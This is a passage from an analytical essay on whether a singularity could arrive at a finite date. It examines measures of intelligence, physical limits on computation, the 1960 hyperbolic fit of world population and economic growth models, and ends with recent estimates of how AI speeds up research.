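Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms. He doubts that one program is more intelligent than another if both always give the same answers and it just gives them sooner. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, also argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

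Speed and intelligence are hard to separate completely, because extra time often improves an answer. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better results the longer they run. On simple search problems, some eventually find the best possible answer, but on most realistic learning problems they level off below it.

To find out whether intelligence has a maximum, Hutter needs a definition. He and Shane Legg had proposed that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had turned this into a number:

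$$\Upsilon = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu$$

Here $V_\mu$ is how well an agent can expect to do in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates that environment, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. Its choices are uncomputable, so no computer can run it, but real agents might get closer and closer to its score.

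Skill at a game can have a maximum. Tic-tac-toe has a strategy that never loses, which children can learn and a player who thinks a million times faster cannot improve on. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. That takes far too much computing to be practical, so chess programs can only approach perfection.

Hutter then shows how to create a singularity out of nothing. Suppose a chess program's score $I$ rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1, perfect play, at time $t=1$. Instead of $I$, someone reports

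$$J = \frac{1}{1-I}$$

which is 10 when $I$ is 0.9, 1,000 when $I$ is 0.999, and infinite at $t=1$. It even obeys $dJ/dt = J^2$, the hyperbolic law behind the four-year sum. But the program has simply learned to play perfectly. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which an extra 0.001 makes a program only slightly better.

His one reason to hesitate is that among competitors who are all close to perfect, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, as a fraction of a second decides a race. The last steps towards the maximum would then be very important, but intelligence still could not exceed it.

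The maximum of 1 also doesn't show how far below it humans are. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the maximum, but he can't rule it out. If humans were near it, software minds would differ from them mainly in speed and in how much information they had, and an outsider could follow what the software minds were doing by watching a recording in slow motion.

### When an infinite score means that a test is finished

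Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Switching between similar measures never changes whether or when there is a singularity, even if growth is exponential on one and only linear on the other. Hutter's $I$ and $J$ are not similar, since $J$ can go to infinity while $I$ stops at 1.

Ord warns that a popular measure of AI progress may have this problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI systems usually fail at it. Ord argues that an infinite "time horizon" would mean only that AI could do the kinds of computer work in the test at any length and with perfect reliability. The same system might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing.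 A time horizon is also a duration rather than a speed, so Ord doubts that a rising one would lead to rapidly shrinking generation times.

Ord has a similar worry about computing power. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer. With unlimited computing power, a system might master all such problems and still do poorly on others where nobody has a clear way to rate an answer. So a quantity could become infinite by a fixed date, without paradox, and people might still be better than machines at some things afterward.

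### What chess ratings show

After rejecting a literal singularity, Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion as well, in his next post for CITP, the Princeton policy centre. Over more than thirty years, computers became exponentially faster and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace. The programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. Felten suggested that designing intelligent machines may be like this, so that a machine's progress in design rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

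$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\log I$$

Intelligence then grows like $t\log t$, barely faster than linearly.

Readers objected, as Ord does, that the straight line came from the choice of scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If one player is twice as strong as another by that measure, the odds between them are two to one, and every 400 points of difference in rating multiplies the odds by ten. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year, so their strength by the basic measure grew exponentially, rising by a third each year and doubling every two years and five months.

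In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one or the reverse. He argued that Elo was still the natural choice, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and because the US Chess Federation's classes of players are evenly spaced on it. Elo is a reasonable way to describe chess players, but that doesn't show that a machine's usefulness as a designer follows the same scale.

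The same change of scale can be applied to Felten's feedback loop. If $J = e^I$, his equation becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = kJ\log\log J$$

and $J$ grows faster than any exponential. So whether his loop "explodes" depends on whether one looks at $I$ or $J$. Neither ever becomes infinite at a finite date, however, so his case against a literal singularity survives the change of scale, provided he is right about how machine design works. Chess can't settle that, because chess programs do not design their successors. Measuring how much calendar time successive improvements take would be more informative, since time doesn't have to be rescaled.

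Felten's other point about chess does not depend on the scale. He reckoned that a program that makes a mistake in one move out of a hundred, and plays fifty moves a game, would play about half its games without a mistake. It would then score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so its rating would be no more than about 200 points below perfection. Using the computer scientist Ken Regan's research on error rates, he estimated that perfect play would rate around 3600. The best programs were then at 3400 or 3500, so at 50 points a year only a few years of progress remained. One reader, a master of correspondence chess, doubted that programs were so close to perfection and proposed testing them on positions with seven pieces or fewer, for which computers have already worked out perfect play.

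### Thorstad's case against acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond ours.

Thorstad calls the growth claims extraordinary. He cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion, since at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. He wants strong evidence before he believes that growth will be faster than exponential.

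Hyperbolic growth follows from assumptions about how fast research effort and the difficulty of research grow. People who predict such growth therefore need evidence for those assumptions, and an extreme-looking result is a reason to check them carefully.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy ones go first. He gives three examples:

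- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. Moore's law continued only because companies put in vastly more labour and capital.

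He adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help much, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

The best reply is that the supply of research can grow faster than its difficulty. Thorstad concedes in a footnote that his claim is about what a *fixed* amount of research achieves, not how much research AI can supply. In his chip example, productivity falls eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling takes roughly 14% more research than the last. At that rate, the total in Yudkowsky's series rises from four years to about 4.7. After twenty doublings, the next one takes 15 times as much research as the first, but the researchers think a million times as fast.

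This works only where the thing being improved also does the research. A new drug does not make chemists work faster, so nothing offsets the fortyfold fall in the productivity of drug research. The calculation also covers only thinking, while Moore's law also needed increasingly expensive factories. Finally, it assumes that difficulty keeps rising at its old rate, which cannot be true close to a limit.

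**Bottlenecks.** Thorstad expects Amdahl's law to limit self-improvement in software as well as in factories, especially if today's algorithms are already near the best possible. Even so, these bottlenecks may leave room for very large gains. In *the missing half of ai futurism debates*, Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI would get far better very quickly once all AI research was automated, and writes that the bottlenecks "don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this".

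**Physical constraints.** Thorstad's example is again the transistor. The smallest were about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly produces heat that is hard to remove, and a new factory costs billions. He reports that most forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it already had. His largest count is 114 billion transistors, for 2022. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), a processor announced in January 2026 has almost three times as many. Progress had not stopped by then, though fitting more transistors into one product is easier than making each one smaller.

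**Small returns on computing power.** From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. If intelligence grows this much more slowly than hardware, he argues, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in hardware, and hyperbolic growth would need hardware to grow even faster.

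Some of those linear gains are Elo ratings, so Ord's objection applies to them. Thorstad replies that anyone who dislikes his measures is welcome to find better ones that show exponential growth. But even if he is right about the returns, a feedback loop might supply the hardware. Suppose intelligence is the logarithm of hardware, $I = \log H$, and hardware grows at a percentage rate proportional to the intelligence of its designers. Then

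$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH\log H, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = kI$$

Hardware grows doubly exponentially and intelligence grows exponentially. Neither becomes infinite in finite time, so Thorstad's argument counts against a fixed date for a singularity here, but it doesn't rule out acceleration.

#### Better at the task, or better at improving

Thorstad also examines the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have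 been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

Walsh makes a related distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving at tasks. When he wrote, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not improved deep learning itself. People had made the improvements to deep learning, with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning.

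Walsh's example is out of date. Ord lists AI systems that have found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, written code for their successors and run experiments to improve other AI systems. The distinction is still useful, because a system can do all of these things well while each improvement is smaller than the last. Walsh, like Chalmers, warns that the gains could shrink so fast that their total stays bounded.

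Some problems also get harder faster than any computer improves. A search that must try every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices takes $2^n$ steps, so doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only one more choice in the same time. Other problems can't be solved by any program, however fast the computer. Walsh accepts that these results mostly concern the worst case and that AI often finds shortcuts that are good enough, but he argues that shortcuts have limits too.

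None of these arguments shows where the limits are. Walsh himself expected machines to exceed human intelligence within thirty or forty years, and saw no reason to think the limits are close to the human level or far from it.

### The energy limit on computing

Physics sets a firmer limit on processing speed. In the early 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about $2 \times 10^{47}$ bits per second per gram of its mass. A mass $m$ contains energy $mc^2$, and quantum mechanics limits how finely a computer can distinguish energies in a given time. Dividing $mc^2$ by Planck's constant $h$ gives the bound, which he rounded up.

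Critics objected to how Bremermann had used the uncertainty principle. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, relies instead on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so

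$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

For one kilogram, with all of its mass available as energy, this comes to $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. *Molecular Electronics* gives the same bound as $4mc^2/h$, four times Bremermann's expression, so the two bounds are only two doublings apart despite the dispute about the reasoning.

Using more processors doesn't help. As *Computational capacity of the universe* explains, if a computer divides its energy among $N$ logic gates, each gate runs $N$ times more slowly, so the total number of operations stays the same. In a time $t$, a computer with energy $E$ can perform at most $2Et/\pi\hbar$ operations. Quantum computers can come close to this limit for the energy they actually use, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025). The limit is finite whenever $E$ and $t$ are, so performing infinitely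 many operations before a fixed date would need infinite energy. This is why Tipler had to find an unlimited supply of energy in a collapsing universe.

Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's "ultimate laptop". Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform at most about $10^{40}$ operations per second.

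### How many doublings are left

The processor announced in January 2026 was NVIDIA's Rubin. NVIDIA gives its speed as 33 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, and up to 50,000 trillion on the 4-bit numbers that many AI programs use. Suppose that the processor weighs one kilogram with everything it needs to run, and that one arithmetic operation counts as one of Lloyd's elementary operations. Then

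$$\log_2\frac{5.4\times10^{50}}{3.3\times10^{13}} \approx 124 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log_2\frac{5.4\times10^{50}}{5\times10^{16}} \approx 113$$

so about 120 doublings separate the processor from the bound. Both assumptions are crude, but errors in them make little difference. If one arithmetic operation takes a thousand elementary ones, there are ten fewer doublings to go. If the processor weighs only 100 grams, there are about three fewer.

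In the four-year sum, every doubling takes two subjective years, so the minds reach the bound after about 240 subjective years. They then think $10^{36}$ times as fast as at the start, and about $10^{-28}$ seconds of the four calendar years remain. At that constant speed, the remaining time lasts them four more subjective years, so year 4 arrives after about 244 and the horizon stops receding. Outsiders see the speed peak at an enormous but finite value instead of becoming infinite as in the equation.

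Lloyd calculated that computers would need 250 years to reach his bound if Moore's law could somehow continue. The two figures are close because the minds in the four-year sum experience Moore's law at its usual pace.

The minds need not die in year 4. If they keep running at top speed, they will experience more than $10^{28}$ subjective years in every calendar second after that. But this long future still comes after year 4, as it does for everyone else, and lasts only as long as their computers do.

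#### Nearer ceilings

Lloyd's bound counts all the operations in a computer, most of which happen in parallel. Thinking speed depends on how quickly one step can follow another, which the speed of light limits much more tightly. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a one-litre computer about 10 centimetres wide. If a second of human thought takes a thousand steps in a row, as Cannell assumed, and a signal has to cross the computer at each step, the mind can run at most three million times as fast as a person. Further operations could support more minds, but they couldn't make any mind faster. A smaller computer would raise the limit, and the extreme case is a black hole, but Lloyd estimates that one weighing a kilogram would evaporate in about $10^{-19}$ seconds.

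Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives rough estimates of how much room AI has to improve in practice. A human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in a lifetime of learning, while Forethought assumes that training GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$, which suggests software could become at least $10^5$ times as efficient. Data and algorithms better than the brain's might add a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$, for a total of around $10^{12}$. Chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and designs that avoid erasing bits might go further.

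The table applies each ceiling to the four-year sum. For the software and chip estimates, it assumes that every gain in efficiency makes the minds faster.

| Ceiling | Doublings | Subjective years until the minds reach it | Calendar time left before year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals crossing a one-litre computer | 21.5 | 43 | 42 seconds |
| Better software only | 40 | 80 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Better software and chips | 60 | 120 | $10^{-10}$ seconds |
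| One kilogram of ordinary matter | about 84 | about 170 | $10^{-17}$ seconds |
| Lloyd's bound for one kilogram | about 120 | about 240 | $10^{-28}$ seconds |

Outsiders would hardly notice the difference between these ceilings, because even the lowest is reached with less than a minute of the four years left. In insiders' subjective time, the lowest is within a working life and the highest is several generations away.

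More matter would raise the ceiling on total computing, and Ord notes that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. But a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a limited speed can gain matter only in proportion to the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential growth.

Nor would a real ceiling stop growth as abruptly as the table suggests. With Ord's extra term for the slowdown near a ceiling $V$, thinking speed $v$ might follow

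$$\frac{dv}{dt} = kv^2\left(1-\frac{v}{V}\right), \qquad \frac{dv}{d\tau} = kv\left(1-\frac{v}{V}\right)$$

The second equation, which uses the inside clock, describes an ordinary S-curve. With Lloyd's bound as the ceiling, insiders would see more than two centuries of steady exponential growth, then a few decades in which progress slowed toward zero. Outsiders would see hyperbolic growth that suddenly went flat, because those last decades would take far less than a billionth of a second on the outside clock.

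## Whether history has followed a path to infinity

If hyperbolic growth is possible, history may contain examples, and the best-known candidate is world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted world population to a hyperbola that became infinite in late 2026. Their full title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. That day has now passed, so theirs is one of the few dated singularities that anyone can check.

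### The doomsday equation

The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ the calendar year. The typical error was about 7%. They put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.009 and in the date at five and a half years.

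Their mechanism starts from the difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each does worse as the bottle fills. People can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, so von Foerster and colleagues let the growth rate *rise* with population:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1/k}$$

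With the fitted $k$ of 0.99, this is the power law with $r = 1 + 1/0.99$, or about 2.01. When the population doubles, its percentage growth rate roughly doubles too.

The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, but the fit had an error of five years, too large to identify a day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He also didn't expect the population to become infinite. According to News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, *Time* magazine reported soon after publication that he wanted to dramatise where runaway growth leads. Von Foerster and colleagues thought technology would keep feeding everyone, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, to hold the average family to slightly more than two children.

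They were serious about the curve, though. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also extended the curve backwards for fun, and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### What happened instead

On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces the United Nations figures, which show growth of 0.83% this year. These are projections from 2024, and the next revision is due in 2027, according to The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026). The US Census Bureau's count is slightly lower, at 8.2 billion in July, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

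The table compares the 1960 curve with the UN's mid-year figures. The last column uses the rule that, on a hyperbola with $r=2$, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate.

| Year | 1960 curve, billions | UN figure, billions | Growth that year | Singularity date implied by that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.58% | 2024 |
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.28% | 2007 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.80% | 2031 |
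| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.76% | 2047 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.35% | 2074 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.27% | 2089 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 0.84% | 2144 |

When the world left the hyperbola depends on whether one measures the population's growth rate or its total. The growth rate peaked in 1963, three years after the paper, and fell below the curve's rate in about 1974. Total population stayed above the curve for another two decades and fell below it in 1993 or 1994. IBTimes UK's *'End of the World' Is 12 Days Away, According to 1960 Study* (2026) reports that the historian Alan MacEachern also puts this crossing at around 1993.

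If growth had only slowed to exponential, the implied date would have receded by one year per year. Instead, it receded by 137 years in the 62 years from 1963 to 2025. Even the number of people added annually has fallen, from 94 million in 1990 to 69 million now.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, whom News.at interviewed, thinks the formula could never have worked as a forecast. Most of the acceleration came from falling death rates, especially among children, and once few children die, further declines add little to growth. After that, growth can speed up only through more births, which have a biological limit. The 1960 curve required population growth of 4% a year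 by 2002, which few countries have ever reached without immigration, and 15% by 2020, which none could reach.

### When the hyperbola began

In a re-analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that a single hyperbola does not describe all of human history. He divides it into four periods:

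| Period | Type of growth | If it had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | 0.2 billion people today |
| 3000 BCE to about 1700 | faster than exponential | 0.8 billion people today, infinite in 3130 |
| About 1700 to 2000 | close to hyperbolic | infinite in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | slowing | a peak in 2030, by his forecast |

One equation covers the first two periods:

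$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{T} + \frac{N^2}{C}$$

Growth is exponential while population is small and the first term dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as population rises and the second term becomes larger. Around 1693 the constants changed and population began to grow about four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He supports this by showing that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000.

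The shift makes it harder to predict a date from a growth curve. On Yakovenko's fit, a perfectly informed statistician would have forecast a singularity in 3130 if working in 1690, and in 2030 if working a century later. Elizabeth I therefore could not have predicted the date to within 110 years. Even modern data don't fix the date precisely. Yakovenko notes that Johansen and Sornette, using figures up to 2000, got decent fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050 by adjusting the exponent. He prefers 2030 because it is the only one of the three that can be joined smoothly to the slowdown since then.

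His account of how the growth ends is less convincing. He replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's figure for July 2026, 8.30 billion, is already above that peak. He fitted World Bank data, which run a little lower, but his curve also puts current growth at about 0.3% a year, well under half the UN's rate. The UN forecasts a peak of about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

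But Yakovenko has a good reason for expecting *some* break around now. By the rule behind the table of implied dates, the time that population needs to grow by a factor of $e$ equals the time left before the singularity, so it shrinks from 300 years to 30 as the singularity gets closer. It can't fall much below a human lifetime, because people take decades to grow up and have children. This is literally a minimum generation time, and it stopped the loop long before any ceiling on the number of people could.

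### Why more people might mean faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer gave the 1960 equation an economic foundation in 1993. He made two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that people multiply until income per head is back at subsistence level, so technology determines how many can live on a fixed amount of land. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology $A$ then improves in proportion to population:

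$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gN, \qquad N \propto A^{1/s}$$

where $g$ is a constant and $s$ is land's share of output. If $s$ is a third, a doubling of $A$ supports eight times as many people. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{g}{s}N$$

which is von Foerster's law with an exponent of exactly 2.

Kremer tested this by comparing population growth rates with population levels from a million years ago to 1990. He found that they rose together until the last few decades. But the figures for early periods are reconstructions, and some rest on little more than a guess at how many people the land could feed.

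His other test compared regions instead of relying on a long series. As the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster technologically. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about five people per square kilometre, while the Americas had about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's technology was simpler still, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. The order fits this prediction, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

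An exponent of 2 is also suspiciously high, because it requires that ideas never get harder to find and that twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. With Jones's two parameters added to Kremer's model, the exponent becomes $1+\lambda-\beta s$. Using the economy-wide estimates from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, $\lambda=3/4$ and $\beta=2.4$, and a land share $s$ of one third, the exponent is 0.95, which makes growth slightly slower than exponential. Either ideas were easier to find in the past, or part of the acceleration came from something other than the number of inventors, such as writing, trade or Yakovenko's fossil fuels.

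### A few exponentials instead of one hyperbola

Hanson read the same history differently, fitting two million years of estimated world output with a short series of exponential phases in a paper first drafted in 1998. In this fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial phase. He later gave the industrial figure as roughly 15 years, which is closer to the world economy's actual doubling time.

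On this reading, the growth rate stays the same for a long time and then jumps, rather than rising steadily, and each jump has its own causes. An observer could not have predicted from the farming era when industry would come. Hanson thought another jump might follow within a century or so. If it were as large as the last two, between 60-fold and 250-fold, a doubling time of 15 years would shrink to between three weeks and three months. Output would still be finite at every date.

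A hyperbola and a staircase of exponentials are hard to tell apart when the data are this poor. The difference is that a hyperbola's growth rate rises within each phase, not only between phases. Yakovenko's fit partly supports both, since he finds nearly five thousand years of gradual acceleration and also an abrupt change around 1700.

Hanson's series of growth phases does not rule out reaching infinity in finite time either. Each phase multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings. If such phases went on forever, each a hundred times as fast as the last, all the phases after the industrial one would together take only about 1% as long as it did. Hanson did not propose this, and two jumps between phases are very little evidence that the pattern would continue.

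### Roodman's 2047

In 2020, David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the fullest attempt yet to fit a hyperbola to economic history. He used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model includes random shocks, such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, that push output off its path. Because growth depends on the level of output, each shock also changes later growth. The model therefore produces a range of dates for the singularity, with a median of 2047.

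Roodman took the infinite output as a sign that the model left something out, not as a forecast, since no economy can escape the limits of energy and matter. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the model allowed for collapse as well as explosive growth. He concluded that the long record looks unstable, and that people should not assume steady growth of a few per cent a year just because they are used to it.

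That weight seems about right, because growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades has been slower. More importantly, the model's equation includes only total output, not population, so it cannot account for richer societies no longer having more children. Its median date assumes that output still feeds back into growth as strongly as it did when most of the gains went into larger populations.

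### Tests on the modern economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in recent data instead, in work he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He defines a singularity as a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth driven by computing, even if output never becomes infinite.

In his analysis, the outcome depends on how easily computers and what they produce can replace other things. If they replace them easily, computing takes over more of the economy as it gets cheaper, and the whole economy starts to grow as fast as its fastest part. If they don't, people eventually spend most of their money on whatever computers can't make cheaper, and those slower parts determine how fast the economy grows.

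If the first case were under way, consumers would be shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. Capital would be earning a growing share of income, information technology would be a growing share of capital, and productivity and investment per worker would be growing at an accelerating rate. Nordhaus found that most of these signs were absent. Spending was, if anything, drifting towards the slow sectors, and productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that the singularity would still have been about a century away.

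He concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end before the current wave of AI, and the tests could turn positive quickly if AI proves a much better substitute for workers than earlier computers were. This makes the tests worth repeating, which a reader can do in any year because they use figures that national statisticians already publish.

### How the loop broke

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, in conversation with Christiano, developed an explanation of why economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960, after the doubling time of the world economy had shortened for thousands of years. For most of history, better technology meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventions. Alexander argues that greater wealth stopped leading to more people because couples who could afford more children chose to have fewer.

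Machines replaced some of the missing labour, as when one tractor did the work of many farmhands. But they could not invent better machines, so they did not complete the feedback loop. Sending more people to university helped rich countries for a while, but the share who attend cannot keep rising indefinitely.

One reader objected that Alexander's chart measured time backwards from 2020. Counting from 2050 or 2100 instead bunches the latest points together, so that a straight line passes through them and the break almost disappears. Kurzweil's milestones have the same problem. Alexander pointed to a chart by Christiano that shows the same break but needs no end date, because it plots growth against the *size* of the economy. The population figures also support him, since they are far better than estimates of ancient output and clearly show the turn in 1963.

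The explanation also gives the Industrial Revolution a different role than Hanson's account does. Following Christiano, Alexander suggests that total output may have stayed on the same hyperbola throughout, but that it began to grow faster than people could multiply, so the gains made individuals richer for the first time. He admits that this rests on judging heavily processed graphs by eye. When he plots the British figures another way, it is much less obvious that the Industrial Revolution broke the trend for income per head but not for total output.

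AI could restore the missing link between wealth and the number of researchers. If a computer can do research, money can buy more computers to do it, and nobody has to wait twenty years for new researchers to grow up. Alexander thought this would put hyperbolic growth "back on" even if the machines were not much smarter than people, until some other bottleneck stopped it.

The argument is reasonable, but history supports only part of it. Growth can accelerate for a long time when more output leads to more inventors, as it did in the past, but that doesn't show it would do so now. Ideas are harder to find, and with modern estimates Kremer's law gives growth just short of exponential. An AI population would also have a minimum generation time, set by how fast people or robots can build chips and power stations, though it is probably much shorter than a human childhood. If AI restored the loop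 from output to inventors, growth could therefore follow the accelerating curve further than population did before the loop broke.

### More minds, not faster ones

None of this history bears on the receding horizon, because the people in it did not think faster. Writing, schools and calculators helped them think better and avoid repeating work, but $v$ stayed at 1, so the inside clock and the outside clock agree. Someone born on the day *Doomsday* appeared had, by the predicted date, aged 66 years on both clocks. If population had followed the curve all the way, that person would have reached the singularity with no extra time to prepare for it.

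If the exponent in the formula were exactly 1, humanity's combined thinking would have grown without limit, reaching an infinite number of person-years before the date. With the fitted exponent of 0.99, the total after 1960 is about 19 trillion person-years, so whether the total is infinite depends on the exponent's second decimal place. In either case, no single person would have lived through more than an ordinary share of that thinking.

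Minds that sped up in step with a hyperbola of $r=2$ would see steady exponential progress in their own subjective time, whereas people whose numbers grow hyperbolically see the acceleration itself. Yakovenko observes that ten thousand years ago the characteristic time of population growth was far longer than a lifetime, so individuals hardly noticed any change, but that it is now short enough for society to be transformed within a single lifetime.

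## What AI development in 2025 and 2026 shows

AI could restore the feedback loop from output to inventors, which broke in the 1960s, but only to the extent that AI does the inventing. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators began publishing figures on how much of this work AI does. These figures are relevant to the exponent in the growth law, the generation time, the speed of research and the shape of the curve.

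### The exponent for AI research

A software-driven singularity needs an exponent above 1. In 2025, Eth and Davidson compared algorithmic improvements with the research effort behind them and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

In the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. Their range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If the number is above 1, the feedback makes the growth rate rise over time. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, the number is $1/\beta$ in Jones's equation and the exponent is $r = 2-\beta$. The last column assumes that efficiency starts out growing at 100% a year.

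| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of total research | $\beta$ | $r$ | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 6 years |
| 3.6 | 0.28 | 1.72 | 1.4 years |

The estimates therefore don't settle whether the singularity has a calendar date. But every value of $r$ in the table is below 2, so if all the gains went into thinking speed, the minds involved would never reach the singularity in their own subjective time.

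The 2026 simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which a singularity arrives within six years, measures AI by its efficiency too. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. But the bound holds only if the rest of the model is right, and such equations do not include a minimum generation time.

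Better estimates would need a company's own records of algorithmic progress, staff and computing power. METR, which tests AI systems, saw records of all three at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How long a generation takes

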